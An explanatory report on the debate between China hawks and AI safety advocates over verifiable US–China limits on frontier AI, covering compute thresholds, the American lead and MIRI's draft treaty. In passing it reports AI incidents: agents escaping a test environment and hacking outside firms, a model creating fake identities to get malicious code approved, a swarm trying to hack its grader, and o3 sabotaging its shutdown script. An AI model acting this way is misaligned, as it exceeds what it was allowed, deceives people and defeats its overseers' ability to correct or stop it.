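# China hawks' doubts about verifiable US–China agreements on AI risk

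## What the dispute is about

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their governments have talked, on and off, about AI's dangers. Americans who follow the talks disagree about what they should achieve. Some want an agreement under which both countries would restrict the most advanced AI. Others expect that China would break such an agreement and that the United States would not find out in time, so signing would give China an advantage. No such agreement exists. By the end of November 2026, the two governments had promised to keep talking and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. By the American account, their leaders had also agreed that humans should have a part in major military decisions.

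### Hawks and safety advocates

China hawks see China's government as a hostile rival and favor pressure over accommodation. Many work in Congress, the security agencies and Washington's think tanks. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the conservative Heritage Foundation's reading of that May's summit in Beijing, illustrates this view. It says that strategic competition continues unchanged and that further meetings are for managing tensions and testing commitments.

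AI safety advocates prioritize preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, whoever builds it. Many have worked at the companies they criticize. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly quit the American developer Anthropic in 2026, accused it and its competitors of "gambling with our lives", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

One person can belong to both groups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that stricter regulation of the most advanced AI would require cooperation between the United States and China, but has also warned that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power.

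Hawks and safety advocates have often been allies on export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing to China. Hawks support the controls because they hold back a rival. Many safety advocates support them partly because a longer American lead would leave developers more room for caution, and partly because chips are among the few ingredients of AI that a government can count. The controls are still tightening. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. But the two groups disagree about what the American lead is for. Hawks want to keep and extend it, while many safety advocates would trade some of it for an agreement that slowed both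 countries down.

Such proposals have met suspicion in both capitals. President Donald Trump at first dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the race, while Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings a "fearmongering" tactic to help the United States. ChinaTechNews.com adds that the tone had softened by late September, but the episode suggests that negotiators could assume little good faith.

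### Some terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the best model of 2023 would be unremarkable now. The US and Chinese governments have no settled definition of the term. Before their September 2026 talks, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected them to start with basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

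Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousands in data centers. The usual measure of training compute is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, some 24 times as much, but labels that figure speculative.

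Many proposals for restricting AI set a ceiling on compute, measured in FLOP, because large amounts of compute need chips, buildings and electricity, which leave traces. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Much also depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, yet it scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of overall capability.

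Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It goes well beyond misbehavior. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, and in August news came out that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Safety advocates see such cases as early warnings, but these cases do not count as loss of control as long as the developer can still shut the system down.

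Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. In nuclear arms control, countries use satellites to count missile silos and send inspectors to bases. AI is harder to check from a distance because a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

### Four kinds of arrangement

AI agreements between the United States and China come in four kinds, which place very different obligations on the parties. News reports often don't distinguish between them.

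A dialogue is a meeting at which officials exchange views. The first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump took place within a round of trade consultations, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A dialogue takes up officials' time, and they may let information slip. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials see a benefit in this, since talks give Washington some insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A dialogue doesn't need inspectors, because each side can see whether the other still attends.

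A declaration is a joint statement of intent by leaders. The US and China made one about nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024 and reached a looser understanding about military AI in Shenzhen in 2026. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A government could break a declaration in secret. The damage would depend on how much the other side had relied on it, and a cautious government will not have changed its own forces because of it.

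An incident channel is a line for reporting serious AI incidents. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set one up in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that it is meant to let either side promptly warn the other. Washington could not tell whether Beijing had reported everything, but any warning it did receive would be useful. If a warning never came, Washington would be roughly where it was before the channel existed, as long as officials did not take silence to mean that nothing had happened.

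(The American text calls this a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text nevertheless says "AI".)

Limits are binding restrictions on building or using frontier AI, such as a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train one model, or a halt to some line of research. Each country gives up something valuable because the other has promised to do the same. If one cheats in secret, it gains on the other for as long as the other complies. This is why only limits, of the four, need strong verification, and why nearly all of the hawks' technical objections concern them.

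### Contacts so far

- May 2024: US and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for the first government talks devoted to AI.
- November 2024: in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 14–15, 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: officials hold the first AI dialogue under Trump, during trade consultations in the United States.
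- September 23–25, 2026: at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agree to set up the incident channel.
- November 19, 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI.

The September agreement also provided for another round of the dialogue in November. In the second week of November, Bessent was still describing the incident channel as something the two countries were establishing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

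### How far ahead the United States is

Much of the argument depends on the size of the American lead, and estimates of it differ. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had examined, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

The method resembles how school exams are scored. It gives each AI model a capability θ and each test question a difficulty δ. The chance that the model answers correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which put all the models on one scale. DeepSeek's model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

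The size of the gap depends on the tests used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model appeared to be only about two months behind. CAISI's results show why. DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions, against 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent against 78 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private result probably deserves more weight. But CAISI is not neutral. The technology site The Decoder says that the center "likely has its own political agenda", and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap where CAISI finds a widening one.

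In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index and found it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below" the newest frontier models in cyber, the field that worries security officials most.

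All these figures measure a backward-looking gap, the time since American models were as capable as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's best American model, can be much longer. On the trend fitted by the blogger scaling01, Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until March 2027, eleven months later. Public comparisons also cover only the models that companies disclose, and scaling01 suspects American companies of holding back their most capable ones.

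Some reports express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), declared the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. That figure compares scores, so it is little help in estimating how many months China would need to catch up.

The 2026 measurements suggest a backward-looking US lead of roughly four to eight months. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The lead may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The gap in chips looks larger.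 Bessent said in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", though he was defending the export controls at the time.

Both sides can use a lead of a few months to support their case. Hawks can point out that a short period of undetected cheating would erase it, while safety advocates can argue that it leaves far too little time to learn how to control a dangerous technology with a competitor closing in.

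### Where the positions part

Three positions have formed. The first, common among hawks, is that the United States should accept no limits for now. Many safety advocates take the second, which is to negotiate limits together with checks strong enough to catch a violation. The third would keep the dialogue and the incident channel and leave limits alone, and it draws people from both groups. What divides them is mostly a matter of how they answer these questions:

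- Do China's leaders fear loss of control themselves, or do they value the talks mainly as a way to slow the United States and loosen export controls?
- How well has China kept its earlier agreements, and does the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons tell us anything about a future one on AI?
- Would courts, journalists and whistleblowers hold the United States to a limit more tightly than anyone inside China could hold Beijing?
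- Could China hide enough chips and data centers to matter?
- What could inspectors learn at a data center that China had disclosed and opened to them?
- Would better algorithms let a violator build a forbidden model with a permitted amount of compute?
- Which mistake would be worse: signing an agreement that China then breaks, or refusing one and racing on until nobody can control the result?

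## The hawks' case against agreeing to limits

Hawks who oppose limits for now make different arguments, but most draw on the same few premises. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is the fullest statement of their case. It was published on May 10, 2026, four days before the summit in Beijing. McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term. Under Biden, he led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council, where he served from 2022 to 2024, according to the biography *Chris McGuire* from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

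With some help from other hawks, the argument runs like this:

1. Beijing's main aim is to catch up. McGuire writes that China's AI priorities come mainly from the fear of falling further behind, and not from the fear of terrorists with a dangerous model. To the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), this implies that the two governments are not negotiating about the same problem. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for the America First Policy Institute, called China a "fast-following adversary" that hopes to overtake the United States by 2030.
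2. China will refuse any limits that bite. McGuire expects Beijing to treat them as arms control, which Chinese military strategists describe as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. Chinese leaders also never went through a Cuban Missile Crisis, which in his view taught Washington and Moscow restraint. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that friends from the Biden administration who had worked on the chip controls gave the same explanation.
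3. China would break any limits it accepted. McGuire thinks it "unlikely to abide" by an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and write that Beijing "intends to cheat".
4. Nobody could detect the violations. McGuire calls any agreement "impossible to verify" at present. Dodge and Hochberg argue that one model can draft a legal brief and, hours later, a phishing campaign, without any change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their paper.)
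5. The United States would comply and lose its lead. Dodge and Hochberg expect American law to enforce a treaty at home, while Communist Party members make sure that nobody obeys it in China. The result would be asymmetric compliance, in which one party keeps an agreement more fully than the other.
6. The lead is itself a safety margin. The smaller the gap, McGuire writes, the more easily China could use AI to threaten the United States. Bessent took a similar view in June, according to Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

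Hawks conclude that Washington should accept no limits on frontier AI while all this remains true.

### How much each premise proves

If Beijing is certain to refuse any agreement, the other premises hardly matter. But that is no reason to avoid proposing one, since the United States would lose little more than its officials' time if Beijing refused. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes Bessent relying on the premise that China would refuse. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on September 8, shortly before that month's AI dialogue.

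This argument is hard to dispute as a reason for the United States not to stop alone, if the lead matters as much as Bessent thinks. But it is incomplete as a reason to reject a joint stop, because it leaves out how China would respond if the United States offered to stop too. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that favors talks on slowing AI, says Bessent could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change his mind or that nothing would. The reasoning can also become circular. If officials in Beijing expect the United States never to pause, they have the same excuse to continue, and each government's refusal will confirm what the other expected.

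Hawks disagree about whether Beijing would refuse limits. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China wants AI arms control, partly to cheat and partly because it is behind and benefits from anything that slows everyone else down. Their view is compatible with McGuire's if Beijing would welcome limits but reject any that came with real inspections. In that case, it would be worth the United States proposing limits with strict inspection clauses just to see how Beijing responds.

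Cheating would do serious damage only if it went undetected for long enough while the United States kept to the limits. McGuire assumes an eight-month American lead. If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers secretly continued at the Americans' old pace, China would catch up in about eight months. If Washington found out after two months, it could resume work with most of its lead intact. Detection and response together therefore have to take less than the breakout time, the time a violator needs to turn a violation into a decisive advantage.

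Mahmood's testimony gives some reason to think that China would need longer than eight months. He suggests that Chinese models trail American ones by a steady interval because Chinese developers largely distill their models from American ones. If he is right, an American halt would leave those developers with nothing newer to copy, and they would find it harder to surpass the American models than to catch up with them.

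The claim about detection matters most. A cautious government has reason to refuse limits if Beijing might cheat without Washington knowing, even if it doesn't believe Beijing intends to. Good detection would also make cheating less likely, since a government has less to gain from cheating if it expects its rival to find out. In *The Trump–Xi Summit*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Harding and Smith (2026) looked at what China did after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China generally followed through on some easily verifiable promises, such as buying American products, but lagged on others.

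Detecting violations would still not be enough. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars but lacked the political will to do anything about it. An agreement on AI would need a US government willing to act on an ambiguous report from its inspectors, even if doing so might lead to a wider quarrel with China.

One version of the hawks' case applies even if neither country cheats. Suppose both countries accepted a ceiling at the level of today's best American models and honored it. American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached the ceiling, eliminating the American lead. A hawk who thinks that lead is indispensable has to reject the agreement, however well compliance can be verified.

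Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, comes close to this position in a letter to the administration, which his office published as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He writes that America must be the first to build AI systems that outperform humans at developing more powerful AI. He would be unlikely to accept a limit on such systems before the United States had them. In principle, a treaty could preserve the US lead by setting a lower limit for China, but Beijing would have little reason to sign it.

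America's lead in AI gives some protection from Chinese cyberattacks and weapons simply by existing, but it protects against loss of control only if American developers use part of it to go more slowly. Dodge and Hochberg want them to go "as quickly as possible". Yet they also cite a Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Senator Banks, too, concedes that whether humans can keep powerful AI under control is unresolved. None of the three explains how a country that never slowed down would use its lead to solve that problem.

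### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire accepts that the United States and China share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists, and that in the long run this will take cooperation. He objects to seeking an agreement now, because he thinks that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. He sees three ways to change that:

- Washington could loosen export controls and let China catch up. It would then have to hope that China kept an agreement and didn't turn its new capabilities against the United States.
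- Washington could apply "maximum pressure", tightening the controls until the gap was much wider.
- Washington could keep its present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

McGuire argues that the United States should pressure China into an agreement by widening its lead in AI, because letting China catch up would mean relying on its goodwill and waiting for a crisis would mean risking a disaster. Chinese companies still get American computing power by buying chips, smuggling them, renting them through the cloud, or making their own with American technology. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so closing these routes could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a grave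 danger and want an agreement that put even modest constraints on it. He also expects that they would be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American models would help Washington detect and punish any cheating.

He would let a dialogue go ahead alongside the pressure, but only about safety, with export controls off the agenda. Experience lies behind that condition. At the 2024 talks, he writes, the United States sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He expects new talks to build relationships and lay a foundation for later negotiations, without changing Beijing's outlook. (He approves of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but does not regard it as a template for anything harder.)

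Others who study the talks dispute this plan. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between experts who think a dialogue requires firm or tighter controls and those who think it requires looser ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticizes McGuire for treating talks on reducing risk as a negotiation over mutual limits.

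McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement now, yet he expects China to fear detection later. Both can be true only if the obstacle to verification is something a longer American lead would remove, rather than something inherent in AI. He doesn't explain how better models would find, say, an undeclared data center.

Extending the American lead would also take time. A lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower makes no progress. Starting from eight months in May 2026, the American lead cannot reach 18 months before March 2027, or 24 months before September 2027. If Chinese developers kept advancing at half the American pace, those dates would move to January 2028 and January 2029. Throughout that time, American developers would be working at full speed with no agreement in force.

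The pressure would also have to last, because McGuire himself says no effective agreement is attainable while China believes it can catch up. Hawks cite very different estimates of how long the controls can hold China back. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, quotes analysts who give the United States 24 to 36 months before a shortage of compute stops constraining China's AI industry. Dodge and Hochberg cite a "half-life" of five to ten years for the advantages that America and its allies hold in chips and chipmaking. On the shorter estimate, the controls might stop working at about the time the lead reached 24 months, and Chinese leaders could reasonably decide to wait. An American government two years ahead might also no longer want to bind itself.

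### Who might sign, and on what terms

Dodge and Hochberg would reject an agreement no matter how large the lead was. They put the chance that a treaty would really limit the most advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero" and call multilateral AI governance an "attack vector". They want the United States and its allies to use their control of chips, tools and skilled people to hold China back, which would not require its cooperation. This is in tension with their claim that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or caps, because export controls also depend on knowing where chips go, and they admit that enforcement is leaky. The best reply on their behalf is that Washington can police sellers at home and press its allies to help, whereas a treaty would require it to monitor what happens inside China.

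The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws a similar conclusion from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognized states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with keeping allies from building their own. But the treaty is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, while limits on frontier AI would restrain the countries already in the lead. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which McGuire mentions, is a closer precedent.

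Members of both parties in Congress distrust Beijing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, favored talks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in Tri States Public Radio's *A look at Trump's goals for his summit in China* (2026) that trust comes from measuring how China did on previous agreements. At a conference held by the research firm Kharon, he said that China's leaders "respond only to strength in negotiations".

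Banks dismisses a "grand bargain" on AI as naive, but he offers a test for smaller agreements. If a policy would serve American security even if China cheated, Washington may as well ask China to adopt it too. A requirement that AI companies report dangerous incidents to their own government would probably pass. A ceiling on compute would fail for anyone who supports it only if China accepts it too. But someone who expected loss of control over frontier AI soon might want American developers to slow down whatever China did, and would then judge that the ceiling passes.

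The Trump administration has followed only part of McGuire's advice. It holds talks, and Bessent's account of why Beijing joined them resembles McGuire's theory. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he said in November that the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks. But the administration has applied much less than maximum pressure. In December 2025 Trump began to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Harding and Smith list this decision among the signs that controls are weakening.

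Heritage's analysts are more open to an agreement than Dodge and Hochberg are. Harding and Smith accept limited cooperation where it advances American interests. In September Harding advised officials to remain skeptical of "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" and to reject any deal that weakened chip controls. He doesn't say what terms he would accept. But most of his objection to guardrails wouldn't apply to an agreement that let inspectors catch violations and Washington punish them, which is the kind many safety advocates want.

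## The safety advocates' case for a checked agreement

Hawks worry about what China would do with the most capable AI, but many safety advocates worry more that nobody could control it. A system that escaped human control and copied itself across the internet could attack Chinese banks and power grids as easily as American ones, so a country would not be safe from it just because one of its own companies had built it first.

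Racing makes this more likely, the advocates argue, because developers need time to find and fix a model's faults, and a close rival leaves them little. But a country that slows down alone gains little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The danger would then come from China instead. So each government has a selfish reason to hold back if the other does, and much less reason to do it alone. American AI companies have the same problem with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each would gain more by cheating.

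### How much fear the argument needs

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument requires. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, finishing level at 70, losing at 40 and a loss of control at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. Leaving aside a loss of control, racing is then worth 70 on average, the same as finishing level, so any gain from mutual restraint must come from avoiding a loss of control. Suppose also that restraint by both countries removes that danger, and that the danger is as great when one country races as when both do.

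| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | Both hold back | Both race | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 70 | 100 | 40 | No chance is high enough |
| 10% | 70 | 63 | 90 | 36 | 74% |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 80 | 32 | 42% |
| 40% | 70 | 42 | 60 | 24 | None |

The last column assumes that a country caught cheating in time ends up in an open race. If p is the chance of losing control and d is the chance of detection, the value of cheating is (1 − p)(100 − 30d), and cheating is no longer worthwhile when that value falls below 70.

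If a reckless AI project carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do better still by racing in secret, so an agreement can last only with good inspections. If the risk is 40 percent, even a government that cheats successfully does worse than one that complies, because its own project endangers it. Inspections still matter because a government that suspects its rival of racing will race too.

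Neither government has to believe that the other is honest. The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks require only that both sides understand how severe the danger is. That may be enough for talks, but not for limits, because in the 10 percent row both governments understand the danger and would still cheat if nobody checked.

Most published estimates of the danger fall in the range where checking an agreement would matter. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) describes a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers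 in which the typical answer was 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control. These estimates are guesses, and they don't measure how much of the risk an agreement would remove, which a government would need to know before signing.

### Why the Communist Party might be afraid

The Center for American Progress bases its case on the Chinese Communist Party's interest in staying in power, so a checked agreement would not require Chinese leaders to care about humanity. Under Xi, the party has gone to great lengths to suppress threats to its rule, from Tibetans and Uyghurs to demonstrators in Hong Kong. An uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across the country could also threaten the party, which could not stop it with arrests.

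The think tank suspects that party leaders feel they control their own AI companies. If so, they would see the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. This is an inference from the party's interests, and its leaders may believe something else.

If the inference is right, it helps the case for an agreement less than it seems to. A party that fears American models and trusts Chinese ones has reason to want American restraint but not its own. Amodei's view is nearly the reverse. He expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", a claim that Shultz (2026) calls untrue in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. An agreement could still rest on these opposite fears, with each government accepting limits on companies it trusts in exchange for limits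 on companies it doesn't. But each would see little harm in quietly exempting its own companies, so the checks would have to be better than those between two governments that feared all frontier AI equally.

### The incidents and the letter

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

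On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. That month Anthropic also disclosed that its internal models had hacked outside sites. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies paused training on their new models but largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

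A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

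The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the whole AI frontier, which they said the world lacked. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as preparation for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary". That wording probably made the letter easier to sign, since people could support it without agreeing on when to slow down or by how much.

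OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", and OpenAI's Pachocki wrote of coordinating to slow future development as needed. Neither company adopted a formal pause. Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma would endorse coordination without pausing, but so would companies that had no intention of slowing down.

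### Amodei's essay

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand the results.

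The other is the Hugging Face incident. By Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with better skills and the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast assumes that developers will not have corrected the faults by then.

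He opposed earlier proposals for a pause because, he says, developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

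1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

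Until the third step succeeds, he would let American companies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. If they slowed by more, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could give China the military power to dominate democracies. But the American lead is shorter than the year or two he hopes for. Measured backward, it is roughly four to eight months, and one forward-looking estimate puts it at eleven. Most of that year or two would have to come either from the step he considers most doubtful or from export controls that lengthened the lead.

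The essay also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) still supports coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had asked in June for the means to do it.

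Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about how much time safety requires. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is more time than any American lead could provide. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. McGuire would presumably reply that a pause would give up the lead that might persuade Beijing to negotiate.

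### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for limits came before any of these events. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, and they could add other powerful countries to the council. MIRI wants as many states as possible to join, because it expects developers elsewhere to catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stop.

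The draft sorts new training runs by the compute they use, with these figures as examples:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train freely.

The upper threshold is much stricter than a freeze at the present level. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 times as much compute to train as the threshold allows, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

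Unlike a ceiling set at the level of the best American models, one this low would not let Chinese developers catch up. Both countries would have to stop large training runs at once, and the United States would keep whatever advantage its existing models gave it. Beijing may find that hard to accept. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to an arrangement that leaves it permanently in second place.

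To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to monitor their use. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about two weeks to reach 10²², so the rule would be much better at preventing large secret training runs than medium-sized ones.

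Better algorithms could make a permitted amount of compute more dangerous, so the draft also restricts research. Governments would prohibit work that advanced AI toward superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would track them through intelligence work, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. MIRI compares these restrictions to existing ones on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But an AI researcher may need little more than a computer to work out a new idea, so a government could miss much of the prohibited research.

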